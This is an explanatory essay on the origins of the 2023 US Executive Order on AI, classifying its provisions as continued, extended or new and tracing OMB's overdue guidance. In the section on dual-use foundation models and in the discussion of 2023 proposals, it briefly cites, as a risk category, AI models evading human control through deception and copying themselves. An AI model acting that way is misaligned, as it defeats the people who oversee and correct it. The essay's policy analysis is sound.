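# The 2023 US Executive Order on AI: which provisions continued earlier work and which came from that year's concern about AI risk

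## What the order contained and how it came to be written

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence", on 30 October 2023, and President Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025. The order gave federal agencies a long list of tasks, from writing guidelines for safety tests to hiring artificial intelligence (AI) specialists, and required the companies that build the largest AI models to report to the government.

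President Biden signed the order eleven months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that made AI a subject of everyday conversation and, soon afterwards, of political alarm. Parts of the order were plainly a product of that alarm, but federal work on AI was already years old. Congress had passed laws on AI, agencies ran programmes on it, and the White House had published a set of principles for it eight weeks before ChatGPT appeared. The rise in attention to AI risk between ChatGPT's release and the signing ("the 2023 surge") therefore explains some of the order but probably not all of it.

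### The parts of the order

*Executive Order 14110* (2023) fills 36 pages in the Federal Register. It assigns more than 100 specific actions to over 50 federal bodies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress* (2024). The first three sections set out the order's purpose, eight guiding principles and definitions, and Sections 4 to 11 take up the principles in turn.

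| Section | Subject | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Safety and security | Testing guidelines, reports from developers of large models, critical infrastructure, biological risks, labelling of AI-made content |
| 5 | Innovation and competition | Attracting foreign AI talent, intellectual property questions, help for small firms |
| 6 | Workers | Research on job disruption and ways to soften it |
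| 7 | Bias and civil rights | AI in criminal justice and in government benefits |
| 8 | Consumer protection | Enforcement of existing law, search for gaps in it |
| 9 | Privacy | Risks from the collection and use of personal data |
| 10 | Government's own use of AI | Guidance from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), an interagency council, hiring and training |
| 11 | International leadership | Common principles and technical standards with allies |

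Section 4 alone holds 27 requirements involving more than 30 federal bodies, with the first due after 90 days. Some of the order's deadlines fell outside the range of 90 to 365 days that *Biden signing new AI order* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023), an Associated Press report, attributes to an official who briefed reporters the day before the signing. Section 10 gave officials 45 days to pick priority areas for hiring AI specialists and gave OMB 60 days to convene the interagency council. Some tasks in Section 4 depended on earlier ones and were due well over a year after the signing. The Commerce Department had 240 days to report on methods for labelling AI-made content and another 180 to turn the report into guidance, and OMB then had 180 more to tell agencies how to label their own material. The Congressional Research Service calculated that this last step was due in June 2025, five months after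 the order was revoked.

To make sure this work was carried out, Biden created a White House AI Council of department heads and senior advisers. Its chair was Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff for policy, who had also been one of the main figures in preparing the order.

### What an executive order can do

An executive order is a written directive from the president. No statute defines executive orders or gives the president a general power to issue them (Richards, 2021, *Executive Orders*), but nobody seriously disputes that the power exists. An order has legal effect only where it rests on the president's own powers under Article II of the Constitution or on a power that Congress has delegated, and a later president can generally undo it.

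Most of Executive Order 14110 consists of instructions to federal officials such as the Secretary of Commerce and the Secretary of Energy, some with deadlines such as 270 days. The order did not bind the whole government, because the definition of "agency" in Section 3 excludes independent regulatory agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission, which Congress has given some independence from the president. Biden could only encourage those agencies to act, and he did so several times in the order.

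Biden needed statutory authority to bind private companies, and Section 4 relies on two laws. It uses the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence, to require reports from developers of the most capable models and owners of very large computing clusters. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act allows the president to regulate dealings with foreigners during a declared national emergency. Biden (2023) relied on it, in a message to Congress, for the rules on cloud companies that rent computing power to foreign customers. The emergency was one that President Barack Obama had declared over foreign cyberattacks in April 2015. The order also applied softer pressure through federal funding, by telling agencies that fund life sciences research to require their grantees to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that followed a new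 screening framework.

Under the first of these powers, Section 4.2 required developers to tell the government what they were training, how they protected the model from theft and what their own safety tests had found. It did not require them to prove that a model was safe, or let officials block a release. At the signing ceremony, Biden made this power sound larger than it was, promising to make companies "prove" that their most powerful systems were safe before anyone could use them (Biden 2023, *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order*).

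### Dual-use foundation models and the measure of computing power

The reporting duties applied to dual-use foundation models, which the order defines in Section 3(k). A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that developers train once and adapt to many jobs. "Dual-use" is an export-control term for goods with both civilian and military uses.

Several parts of the definition are descriptive. The model must have learned from broad data, and generally by self-supervision, which means that it learns by predicting missing pieces of the data (the next word of a sentence, say) without people labelling examples for it. It must contain at least tens of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model that determine its output. It must be useful in a wide range of contexts. The part that does the real work concerns danger: the model performs very well, or someone could easily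 modify it to perform very well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy, or public health and safety. Three examples follow:

- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, across many targets;
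- evading human control or oversight through deception or concealment.

The list of examples is open, since it is introduced by "such as". Safeguards do not take a model out of the category. A model with the underlying ability counts even if its developer has trained it to refuse questions about pathogens, which makes sense if one expects users to find ways around the refusals.

All three examples reflect frontier-risk concern, the worry that the most capable general-purpose models could help cause mass harm or escape human control. The third is the most striking to find in a presidential document because it describes a danger that comes from the model's own behaviour. The first two describe people misusing a tool, and governments have long experience with weapons and hackers.

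The definition is hard to apply because nobody can tell by inspecting a model whether it performs "very well" at such tasks, especially before its training has finished. Biden told the Commerce Secretary to define the technical conditions that determined who had to report, and set a threshold based on computing power to use in the meantime.

To train a model, a computer runs a piece of data through it, measures how far the output is from the right answer, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this until the data or the budget runs out. Training compute is the total number of elementary operations, mostly multiplications and additions, that this takes. A common rule of thumb is about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about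 6 × 10^11 × 10^13, or 6 × 10^24, operations.

The stopgap threshold was 10^26 operations, roughly seventeen times the number in that example. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as the genetic code of organisms, it was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. A separate threshold covered computing clusters in a single data centre with very fast internal connections and a theoretical top speed of 10^20 operations per second. If a cluster of that size ever ran at that speed, it would take about eleven and a half days to perform 10^26 operations and about seventeen minutes to perform 10^23.

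The Congressional Research Service cites researchers' estimates that the general threshold exceeded the compute used to train any model before the order, and that GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model in 2023, fell just short of it. If those estimates are right, the systems that had caused the alarm were below the threshold when Biden signed the order, and the provision was meant for later models.

### From ChatGPT to the first mention of an order

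The White House had an AI policy before ChatGPT. Its centrepiece was the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding document of October 2022 with principles for automated systems that affect people's rights. The Federal News Network's *White House AI 'Bill of Rights' sets higher bar for agencies* reports that the launch came with a list of planned actions by more than a dozen agencies. The fullest account of the following months is *From ChatGPT to executive orders*, by the CNN reporter Diamond, published on 20 June 2023. Several people who had advised the White House told Diamond that they valued the Blueprint but had worried that the administration was paying too little attention to AI. Diamond judged that interest in ChatGPT moved the subject "from the margins to a central priority".

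Some officials had been working on the security side of AI well before that. According to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), Jason Matheny, who held senior White House posts between March 2021 and June 2022, brought in Ben Buchanan from a Georgetown University research centre to help craft AI policy. Buchanan had a leading part in the limits on exports of advanced chips to China and later became Biden's special adviser on AI. Matheny left to run RAND, a think tank that also had a part in drafting the order. The centre where both had worked got nearly all its money from Open Philanthropy, whose main funder had also invested in the AI company Anthropic, and in 2024 Senator Ted Cruz argued that hires of this kind let funders shape federal policy. Buchanan replied that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only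 to Biden and senior White House staff. The hiring records don't show who wrote which provision, but they do show that people with an interest in advanced AI and national security were working in the White House before the public alarm began. The order's security provisions may therefore not all have been a response to ChatGPT.

ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022. Jeff Zients, who knew the technology industry well, became White House chief of staff in February 2023, and one official told Diamond that Zients was an "accelerator" of the AI work. OpenAI released GPT-4 in mid-March. About a week later the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

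In early April, an aide in the Oval Office demonstrated ChatGPT to Biden by asking it to summarise a Supreme Court case about the Delaware River and turn it into a Bruce Springsteen song. That same week, Biden was already publicly telling technology companies to address the risks their products posed to society, the economy and national security (Miller, 2023, *Biden warns tech execs that they must 'address the risks to society'*). From that spring, senior officials met on AI two or three times a week, with the chief of staff's office in charge, and Biden's closest advisers regularly discussed it at their Saturday strategy sessions.

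On 4 May Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google at the White House, and Biden dropped in. The White House readout (2023) lists ten people on the government side, among them Reed, Zients, the Commerce Secretary and the national security adviser. They discussed openness with policymakers, how to evaluate the safety of AI systems, and how to protect those systems against attack. Section 4 later covered all three topics. But officials explained good conduct to the executives by pointing to the Blueprint and to the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance that the National Institute of Standards and Technology had published in January on instructions from Congress.

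Public alarm peaked later that month. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Congress that the industry might "cause significant harm to the world", as the Los Angeles Times' *In San Francisco, Biden says AI has 'enormous promise'* (2023) reported in June. He also joined scientists and other leaders in signing a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

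There was still no public word of an executive order, and outsiders were asking for one. In April the Center for American Progress' *The Needed Executive Actions to Address the Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) called for an immediate order to put the Blueprint into effect. The think tank, which is close to the Democratic Party, repeated the request after the May meeting in *White House Must Take More Action To Address AI Concerns*. It would hardly have done so if the White House had already announced an order. Even amid the talk of extinction, it was asking the White House to carry out the Blueprint, which predated ChatGPT.

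Officials' earliest public mention of an order appears to be in Diamond's report of 20 June, where they listed "executive orders" among several actions planned for that summer but gave no details. On 21 July, when seven companies made voluntary safety commitments, the White House said in *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) that the administration was "currently developing an executive order". The same day, in *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence*, Biden (2023) promised further executive action "in the weeks ahead". The order was still in preparation in mid-September, when eight more companies signed up to the commitments.

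The public record shows no sign that an order was planned before ChatGPT. Diamond's account mentions no such plan, and the advisers' complaints about neglect suggest there wasn't one. Someone could still have written an early draft, since White House staff do not usually announce them. The evidence does support the narrower conclusion that the decision to make a large, government-wide order a presidential priority dates from 2023.

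### Who shaped it, and what worried them

OMB usually circulates a draft executive order among the agencies concerned, Justice Department lawyers check it, and the president sees it at the end. Richards cites research, based on interviews with former officials, that found presidents do not usually get directly involved while agencies are settling the wording. In *How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive order* (Landers and Barr, 2023), a White House official says Biden was involved at every stage of this one. Staff have reason to say that about their president, but the reported details suggest he did more than sign the order. The Cabinet discussed AI at two meetings, and at one of them, in the autumn, Biden asked its members to work up recommendations together. Commerce and Homeland Security led on national security. On 26 October Biden went through the final text with aides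 in the Oval Office, in a meeting scheduled for 30 minutes that lasted 70.

Obama's role is less clear. According to the headline in Landers and Barr, he helped draft the order, but the activities that aides described were conversations with AI executives, academics, advocacy groups and leaders in Congress. The Daily Beast's *Biden Reportedly Asked Obama to Help With AI Plan*, drawing on NBC News, adds that he held video meetings with White House staff at Biden's request. He seems to have been more an adviser and go-between than a drafter. According to an aide, he pressed the executives on both national security and bias and discrimination.

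The people involved expressed that mixture of worries at the time. Reed told Boak and O'Brien that Biden had been "as impressed and alarmed as anyone" after seeing fake images of himself and his dog, and after learning that software could clone a voice from three seconds of sound. Biden wanted to stop criminals from telephoning older Americans in the voice of a relative, so he made labelling AI-made content a priority. He also had social media in mind, because he thought the government had responded to it too late. Reed recalled watching the latest "Mission: Impossible" film with Biden at Camp David. Its villain is a rogue AI that sinks a submarine, and Reed said the film gave the president more to worry about.

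At the signing, Biden spoke first about weapons and hackers, then about deepfakes and telephone fraud, then about privacy, discrimination and jobs. Voice cloning and fake video alarmed the White House in 2023, and neither requires a model that could build a weapon or escape human control. That year's surge in concern about AI therefore only partly overlapped with concern about frontier risk. A provision can be in the order because of the surge without addressing catastrophe.

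The people Biden consulted were just as mixed. The eight experts at the San Francisco meeting on 20 June included Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology, a group critical of how technology companies treat the public, and Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League, who is known for her research on bias in facial recognition. The White House's *President Biden Convenes Leading AI Experts and Researchers* (2023) collects press reports that name both. Labour and civil rights groups, important allies of a Democratic president, pressed for attention to harms that AI was already causing.

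Officials gave two contrasting accounts of where the order came from. Some described it as an urgent response to new technology. Zients remembered Biden saying, "We can't move at a normal government pace," and in June a White House official explained, in MeriTalk's *Biden Preps to Develop Decisive Actions on AI*, that generative AI had grown so much in a few months that "we don't want to solve yesterday's problem". Harris instead stressed continuity, opening the signing ceremony by recalling the work on the Blueprint "before generative AI captured global attention". Section 2 of the order also names the Blueprint, the AI Risk Management Framework and a racial equity order of February 2023 as steps to build on.

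The timing gives some support to the second account. Little more than four months passed between the first public mention of executive orders and the signing of a 36-page text with over 100 assignments, and officials did not come up with all of it in that time. Diamond reported in June that they were compiling an inventory of existing rules that might apply to AI, and that OMB's already "long-awaited" guidance for agencies was due soon whether or not an order followed.

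## How to decide where a provision came from

The speed of the drafting suggests that a good part of the order came from existing work, but does not show which part. Finding out requires dividing the order into pieces and asking the same questions about each. The size of the pieces matters a lot.

### Choosing the unit

A provision could be a section, a directive or a legal duty. A directive is an instruction to a named official to do a particular thing, usually by a deadline. A legal duty here means one that binds someone outside the government.

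The order's sections are too broad to classify as a whole. Section 4, for example, is neither entirely old nor entirely new, because it contains both the reporting duty for developers of large models and Section 4.7, which asks agencies to review the security of datasets that federal law already required them to list.

Sorting the provisions by legal duty would leave out most of the order, because it mostly instructs federal officials. Those instructions are largely to write reports, according to *On the Executive Order*, a close reading posted on the forum LessWrong.

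The remaining option is to classify the order by directive, which works well if directives are split when their clauses have different histories. The order suits this approach because it defines tasks, responsible officials and deadlines much more clearly than earlier orders on AI did, as Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) noted after 90 days.

Counts of the order's directives differ. The Congressional Research Service gives the loosest figure, more than 100. Stanford HAI's *By the Numbers* (2023) lists 150 requirements, based on a line-by-line reading of the order. It records who was responsible for each one, which laws or programmes it related to, and whether it was "time-boxed" (due by a set date), ongoing or open-ended. About 72% had a deadline and the other 42 did not. Chilson (2024), in *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*,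 counted 136 deliverables, including 17 reports, 32 guidance documents and 11 proposed regulations. Chilson, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, was testifying against much of the order before a House subcommittee. The two counts probably differ partly because a deliverable is something an agency has to produce, while Stanford's list also includes standing instructions, such as the one to follow the principles in Section 2.

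Stanford's researchers warned that raw counts do not give the full picture, because the requirements vary so much in scale and complexity. The text of their article lists Section 4 as having the most requirements, but a chart caption lists Sections 5 and 10. The count also depends heavily on how requirements are divided. The Stanford HAI tracker, the spreadsheet behind the count, has one row for Section 4.1(a)(i), which sets three separate tasks, but three rows for the company reporting duty and its thresholds.

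None of these counts separates older requirements from newer ones. The tracker's column for related laws and initiatives is a good place to start, but its entries are included for very different reasons. The AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) is there as earlier work that a directive builds on, the Defense Production Act because it supplies a legal power, and another statute only because it defines a term.

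Measuring provisions by length gives yet another result. Chilson puts the order at just under 20,000 words, which makes it the third longest of more than 9,000 executive orders and 88 times as long as the median one. Section 4 fills about eight and a half of the order's 36 pages in the Federal Register, nearly a quarter. The company reporting duty and its compute thresholds, in Sections 4.2(a) and (b), take up less than one page, under 3% of the order.

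That page drew much of the legal dispute. Chilson's main constitutional objection was to the reporting duty, and the testimony quotes a letter in which twenty state attorneys general described the same duty. An opening statement at a U.S. House hearing attacked the order for invoking the Defense Production Act. Yet Chilson accepted that the president had authority for many of the other directives, and thought the order's legal basis was strongest where it dealt with the government's own use of AI. Judging the order by page count would make the reporting duty seem unimportant, while following only the dispute could make it seem like almost the whole order. Directives are the right unit for tracing origins, but the importance of each has to be judged separately.

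### Continued, extended and new provisions

Each directive falls into one of three categories, depending on whether it had a precursor. A precursor is an earlier law, order, guidance document or programme that required or began the work.

- A **continued provision** directs work that was already required or under way before November 2022, or that belongs to a line of work that was.
- An **extended provision** gives an older programme a new object, power or deadline because of the 2023 surge.
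- A **new provision** has no federal precursor from before November 2022.

The rules for cloud companies clearly extended earlier work. In his message to Congress about them, printed as the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Document 118-75*, Biden described them as "additional" record-keeping and reporting requirements. They relied on an emergency declared in 2015, but the order newly applied it to foreign customers' training of large AI models.

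A provision is harder to classify as continued or extended when its only new element is a deadline. Most of the order's directives have deadlines, so counting every deadline as an extension would leave almost no continued provisions. A short deadline also does not show that officials were alarmed. Stanford's researchers suggested that the tight schedule might reflect work already under way, or a wish to finish before a change of president. A deadline should count as an extension only where other evidence shows that the events of 2023 prompted it.

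### The five tests

Five questions help to place a directive:

1. Does the text cite a precursor?
2. Did a statute already require the work?
3. Was the same agency already doing it?
4. Does the provision regulate something that no earlier rule had named?
5. Does a proposal from 2023 match its wording or numbers?

A yes to any of the first three questions is evidence that the provision continued earlier work, and a yes to either of the last two is evidence that it came from the 2023 concern about AI risk. If both groups get a yes, the provision usually extended earlier work.

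A citation is evidence of where a provision came from only if deleting it would change what someone has to do. Section 10.1(e) requires OMB to issue yearly instructions for agencies' public lists of their AI uses, and to update or replace guidance that began with an order of December 2020. Without the earlier order, there would be no such guidance to replace. Section 2(d) praises the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, the AI RMF and a racial equity order as important steps, but removing those names would not change any official's duties. It is a mistake to treat a courtesy citation like this as the cause of the provisions that follow. The same document can be cited in both ways. In Section 10.1(b)(iv), the Blueprint is the stated source of specific safeguards that OMB has to consider for its guidance.

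**Statutes.** An existing legal requirement is the strongest evidence of continuity, since the agency would have had to do the work without the order. The more specific the requirement, the stronger the evidence. The law on AI work at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Title 15, §278h–1*, requires the institute to advance standards and guidelines for AI and permits it to support research on measurement. Almost anything NIST might do about AI fits that description, so the law explains why Biden gave NIST so many tasks but not why he chose those particular ones. The AI Risk Management Framework is a much closer fit, because Congress specifically ordered one.

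Existing agency work is evidence that a provision continued earlier work only if it began before the 2023 surge in concern about AI. An agency that was already working on a task when the order was issued in October 2023 may have started only that summer, because of ChatGPT, in which case its work was part of the surge.

It also matters whether a provision continues an old policy or only an old idea. In *How testing and experimental infrastructure will let the United States take advantage*, Clark (2022) made the case for AI testing infrastructure to a Senate committee two months before ChatGPT came out. Clark was a co-founder of Anthropic and a member of the government's National AI Advisory Committee. Section 4.1(a)(ii) of the order later directed NIST to help make test facilities available. The testimony shows that the idea was circulating in Washington by September 2022, but testimony does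 not oblige any agency to act, so it is not a precursor.

The definitions in Section 3 are a useful clue to whether a provision deals with something new. The order takes its definition of AI from a 2020 law and its terms for cloud services from a January 2021 order, but it defines "dual-use foundation model", "generative AI" and "watermarking" without citing an earlier source. A new definition doesn't prove that the subject was new, because the order also writes its own definitions of "machine learning" and "testbed", which both existed before 2023.

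Matches with 2023 proposals are the most striking evidence and the easiest to read too much into. In July 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed rules for the most capable models. Its 24 authors came from AI companies, universities and think tanks. Its examples of dangerous capabilities include "evading human control through means of deception and obfuscation". The order's definition of a dual-use foundation model includes "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". An appendix to the paper also mentions 10^26 operations as a possible threshold, the same number as in the order.

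Both matches are unlikely to be coincidences. They show that this part of the order grew out of the 2023 debate about frontier models, which is enough to classify it, but they don't prove that the order borrowed directly from the paper. Anderljung and colleagues gave the number as an example and said they had no definite recommendation. It was also a round number a little above the figures for the largest models of the time, so other people could have arrived at it independently. The shared phrase may come from a third text or from conversations among the same experts.

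An earlier proposal that only partly matches a provision can still help show where it came from. In *Artificial Intelligence*, testimony to a Senate subcommittee in April, Matheny (2023), the head of RAND, proposed using the Defense Production Act to make companies report large computing clusters, training runs and trained models. The order used the same legal mechanism six months later. The testimony suggested different thresholds (more than 1,000 AI chips, 10^27 bit operations and 100 billion parameters), so it is better evidence for the origin of the method than of the numbers.

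None of the five tests relies only on whether something happened before or after ChatGPT's release, because the date alone can mislead. NIST published the AI RMF in January 2023, two months after the release, but it was following a timetable that Congress had set well before ChatGPT came out. The statute, in FindLaw's copy, gave NIST two years from 1 January 2021 to work on the framework.

### Which of the year's worries

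For extended and new provisions, a further step is to identify the motive. Some were responses to concern about frontier risk, and others to worries about generative AI products that people could already use, such as voice-cloning software.

The harm that a provision names is usually the best clue to its origin. Section 4.5 covers labelling AI-made content and preventing sexual images of children and of people who have not consented, and Section 8(e)(iv) encourages action against AI-assisted robocalls. None of these harms requires a frontier model. A provision's scope can also help, because a duty that applies only above a very high compute threshold is unlikely to be about telephone fraud.

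Matching a provision to a 2023 proposal often doesn't show why it was included, because the same proposal could address more than one concern. For example, in the voluntary commitments of July 2023, set out in The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), companies agreed to test new models for their ability to help with weapons, find and exploit software flaws, use tools and control physical systems, and copy themselves. Section 4.2(a)(i)(C) of the order has nearly the same list in the same sequence, though the only weapons it mentions are biological. The companies also agreed to develop watermarks or similar marks for AI-made sound and images, a subject covered in Section 4.5.

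Some provisions that originated in 2023 neither continued earlier work nor came from concern about AI risk. Section 10.1(f) discourages agencies from banning generative AI outright and tells them to give staff access with suitable safeguards. The popularity of chatbots prompted this provision, which was meant to help agencies make use of them.

### A worked example: Section 4.1(a)(i)

Section 4.1(a)(i) gives NIST 270 days to establish guidelines and best practices for safe, secure and trustworthy AI. The general instruction is a continued provision, since NIST already had a statutory duty to advance such guidelines. Under it come three tasks:

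| Test | (A) Companion to the AI RMF for generative AI | (B) Companion to the Secure Software Development Framework | (C) Guidance and benchmarks for AI capabilities that could cause harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cites a precursor | Yes | Yes | No |
| Statute required it | The framework, but not the companion | Only in general terms | Only in general terms |
| Agency already at work | Yes, from June 2023 | Yes, on the original framework | Partly, from June 2023 |
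| New object | Generative AI | Generative AI and dual-use foundation models | Dangerous capabilities |
| Matches a 2023 proposal | Not closely | Not closely | Yes, on cyber and biological testing |
| **Category** | Extended | Extended | Probably new |
| **Motive** | Products | Both | Frontier risk |

Clause (A) passes the deletion check because the companion it asks for could not be written without the AI RMF. NIST had also started on it before the order. In June 2023, the same week as Biden's San Francisco meeting with AI experts, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced a NIST working group on generative AI. According to NIST, the group's initial job was to gather input on how the AI RMF could support the development of generative AI. NIST calls such guidance a profile, which is what clause (A) asks for. The order took over a task that NIST had set itself four months earlier and added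 a deadline.

This does not make clause (A) a continued provision, because the working group was itself a response to the new products. TechTarget's *U.S. concern about generative AI risks prompts NIST study* describes its subject as tools like ChatGPT. In a bulletin inviting volunteers, NIST cited the fast changes that generative AI was causing in "technologies and marketplace offerings". It did not mention weapons or loss of control in that explanation, so worry about products is the more likely motive.

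Clause (B) extends NIST's general guidance for writing secure software, published in February 2022, to cover both generative AI and dual-use foundation models. "Generative AI" includes any app that makes pictures, while the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model depends on dangerous abilities. The clause therefore seems to reflect both of the year's motives, and there is no good way to tell which counted for more.

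Clause (C) is the hardest to classify, but "new" is the better label. Its benchmarks were meant to focus on whether a system could do harm, for instance in cybersecurity or biosecurity, rather than on how well it does its job, which is what ordinary benchmarks measure. The clause cites no earlier work on measuring that, and the companies had promised tests in the same two fields in July 2023. The case for "extended" is that NIST routinely does measurement work, and the working group's medium-term plans already included testing and evaluating generative AI. Someone who regards all of NIST's measurement work as one continuous programme could reasonably choose that label.

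NIST's first steps are not enough to establish where clause (C) came from. By June 2024, Stanford's tracker listed the NIST GenAI Challenge, a programme to evaluate generative AI technologies in general, as one sign of progress on the clause. NIST could have run such a programme without any concern about weapons, which is a good reason to classify a directive by what it asked for rather than by what the agency did first.

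## Rules for the government's own use of AI

The case for continuity looks strongest in Section 10, where Biden instructed OMB to write rules for how federal agencies use AI. Congress had already required such rules in a December 2020 law, and OMB was more than two years late with them when Biden signed the order. One could therefore argue that the surge in concern about AI risk in 2023 added only a new deadline to this part of the order.

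### Two orders and two Acts

President Trump signed Executive Order 13859 in February 2019. *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (Lawrence, Cui and Ho, 2023) describes it as a broad effort to promote AI research, technical standards, training and access to government data. Section 10 does not cite the order and is only distantly related to it. The rules the order called for concerned private uses of AI. It required OMB to advise agencies on how to regulate those uses, and it required agencies with regulatory powers to publish plans for following the advice.

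*Executive Order 13960*, which Trump signed on 3 December 2020, is the closer precedent. It set nine principles for AI in civilian agencies, including accuracy, security, regular monitoring and openness with the public. Each agency had 30 days to name an official responsible for applying the principles. Agencies also had to publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses and plan how to fix or retire any system that did not meet the principles. The Office of Management and Budget had 180 days to post a roadmap of the guidance it planned to write.

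The AI in Government Act became law later that month. Its text, reproduced in the U.S. Code's *Public Buildings, Property, and Works*, gave OMB 270 days to send every agency a memorandum on AI. That made it due on 23 September 2021, though Lawrence and colleagues put the deadline in October. The memorandum had to inform agencies' policies on buying and using AI, recommend ways to remove barriers to its use, and identify best practices for finding and reducing discriminatory effects. OMB had to release a public draft within 180 days of the Act becoming law. Each agency then had 180 days from the final version to publish a plan for complying with it.

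Congress returned to the subject in the Advancing American AI Act of 23 December 2022. The Act belongs to the earlier line of work, although ChatGPT had been released three weeks before. It does not mention chatbots or generative AI, and it made the inventories of Executive Order 13960 a statutory duty. It also directed OMB to consider that order's principles "when developing the guidance required" by the 2020 Act, so Congress was still treating that memorandum as forthcoming fifteen months after its deadline. The Act gave OMB a year to find a way to make AI contracts conform to the memorandum.

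Three clauses of Section 10.1, as printed in the Federal Register, cite these precursors:

- Section 10.1(b)(i) gives each agency's chief AI officer the responsibilities that Executive Order 13960 had assigned to the earlier officials.
- Section 10.1(d)(ii) tells OMB to bring contracts into line with its guidance and pursue the aims that the Advancing American AI Act sets for them.
- Section 10.1(e) bases the yearly inventory instructions on the same Act.

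All three citations pass the deletion test, since removing them would change somebody's duties. But Section 10 never mentions the most important precursor, the AI in Government Act, even though the guidance that Section 10.1(b) requires covers nearly everything in the 2020 memorandum.

### What agencies had done by November 2022

Between late October and mid-November 2022, just before ChatGPT came out, Lawrence and colleagues checked whether the government was meeting its legal duties on AI. They divided the two Trump orders and the AI in Government Act into 45 requirements and searched for public evidence that officials had carried out each one. Where a requirement was ambiguous, they gave the agency the benefit of the doubt.

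The paper confirmed that agencies had met about 27% of the requirements. They had missed another 16%, and for the remaining 58% the public record did not show whether they had complied. (The paper gives the confirmed number as 11, though its percentages fit 12.) The confirmed rate was 39% for Executive Order 13859, 13% for Executive Order 13960 and 17% for the Act. Officials had met none of the Act's four requirements with deadlines. OMB had not issued its memorandum, so agencies could not write plans for complying with it. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which runs federal hiring policy, had neither created a job category for AI work nor estimated how many AI specialists agencies needed.

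Agencies did only slightly better with the inventories, which they had to post by March 2022. Of 220 agencies that the requirement might have covered, 168 had no published inventory, either of their own or within a parent department's. Many of those are small and may have had no AI to list, but even among the 37 parent agencies with more than 400 employees, 21 had published nothing. The housing department's inventory listed no AI uses, although an earlier study had found some there. Only five of 41 agencies had published the regulatory plans due under Executive Order 13859, and the Department of Energy had written "None" in every section of its plan.

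The researchers relied on public documents, so they could have missed work done in private. That matters for many of the 58%, but it hardly affects the finding about OMB's memorandum, because the Act required OMB to release a draft for public comment.

Stanford HAI published the first version of *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy* on 20 December 2022, before the following year's alarm about AI could have influenced it. The study blamed implementation problems on a "leadership vacuum" and a shortage of capacity. Its evidence is mixed on whether OMB's guidance continued earlier work. A statute clearly required the guidance already, but OMB had done little or no work on it.

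### The overdue memorandum

OMB first publicly promised to release draft policies on 4 May 2023, the day Harris met the heads of the AI companies. According to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New Actions to Promote Responsible AI Innovation* (2023), OMB would publish the draft "this summer", and the policies would centre on protecting Americans' rights and safety. An official told reporters that AI was "coming into virtually every part of the public mission", the Federal News Network reported.

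The White House announced the guidance almost seven weeks before officials first mentioned executive orders in public, so the guidance did not originate with the order. It may still have come from that year's concern about AI risk. The announcement also included a public test of chatbots and new research funding, and it came on a day arranged around the makers of those chatbots.

OMB did not release its draft rules over the summer, but published them on 1 November, two days after Biden signed the order. *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, by OMB's director, Young (2023), names the AI in Government Act and the Advancing American AI Act as its basis before mentioning the order. Two days is too short a time to write government-wide rules, so OMB must have been drafting them while White House staff drafted the order. The long list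 of contents in Section 10.1(b) of the order therefore probably describes, at least in part, a document that already existed.

OMB issued the final memorandum, M-24-10, on 28 March 2024. That was 150 days after the signing, as the order required, and two and a half years after the date Congress had set.

Officials described the memorandum's origin differently to different audiences. When a member of the public questioned whether OMB could force agencies to stop using AI that broke the rules, OMB replied in *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024) that its power came from the two Acts and its older authority over federal information technology. It called the 2020 Act "the statute directing OMB to issue this guidance". The White House's press announcement, *Vice President Harris Announces OMB Policy to Advance Governance*, presented the memorandum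 as a core part of Biden's order. The reply is better evidence of the memorandum's origin because OMB had to defend its legal authority in it and could not simply claim credit for the president.

### What the order added

| Provision | Earlier basis | Change in the order | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMB guidance | AI in Government Act | Longer list of contents, new deadline | Continued |
| AI use inventories | Executive Order 13960, Advancing American AI Act | More reporting on risks | Continued |
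| Rules for AI contracts | Advancing American AI Act | New target date | Continued |
| Minimum practices for uses affecting rights or safety | Executive Order 13960, Blueprint | Binding safeguards | Continued |
| Chief AI officers | Responsible officials under Executive Order 13960 | One senior officer in charge | Extended, on thin evidence |
| Governance boards | Agencies' data governance bodies | Senior leaders overseeing AI | Extended, on thin evidence |
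| Advice and staff guidance on generative AI | None | Whole subject | New |
| Hiring drive | Fellowships, planned AI job category | Task force and faster hiring | Extended |

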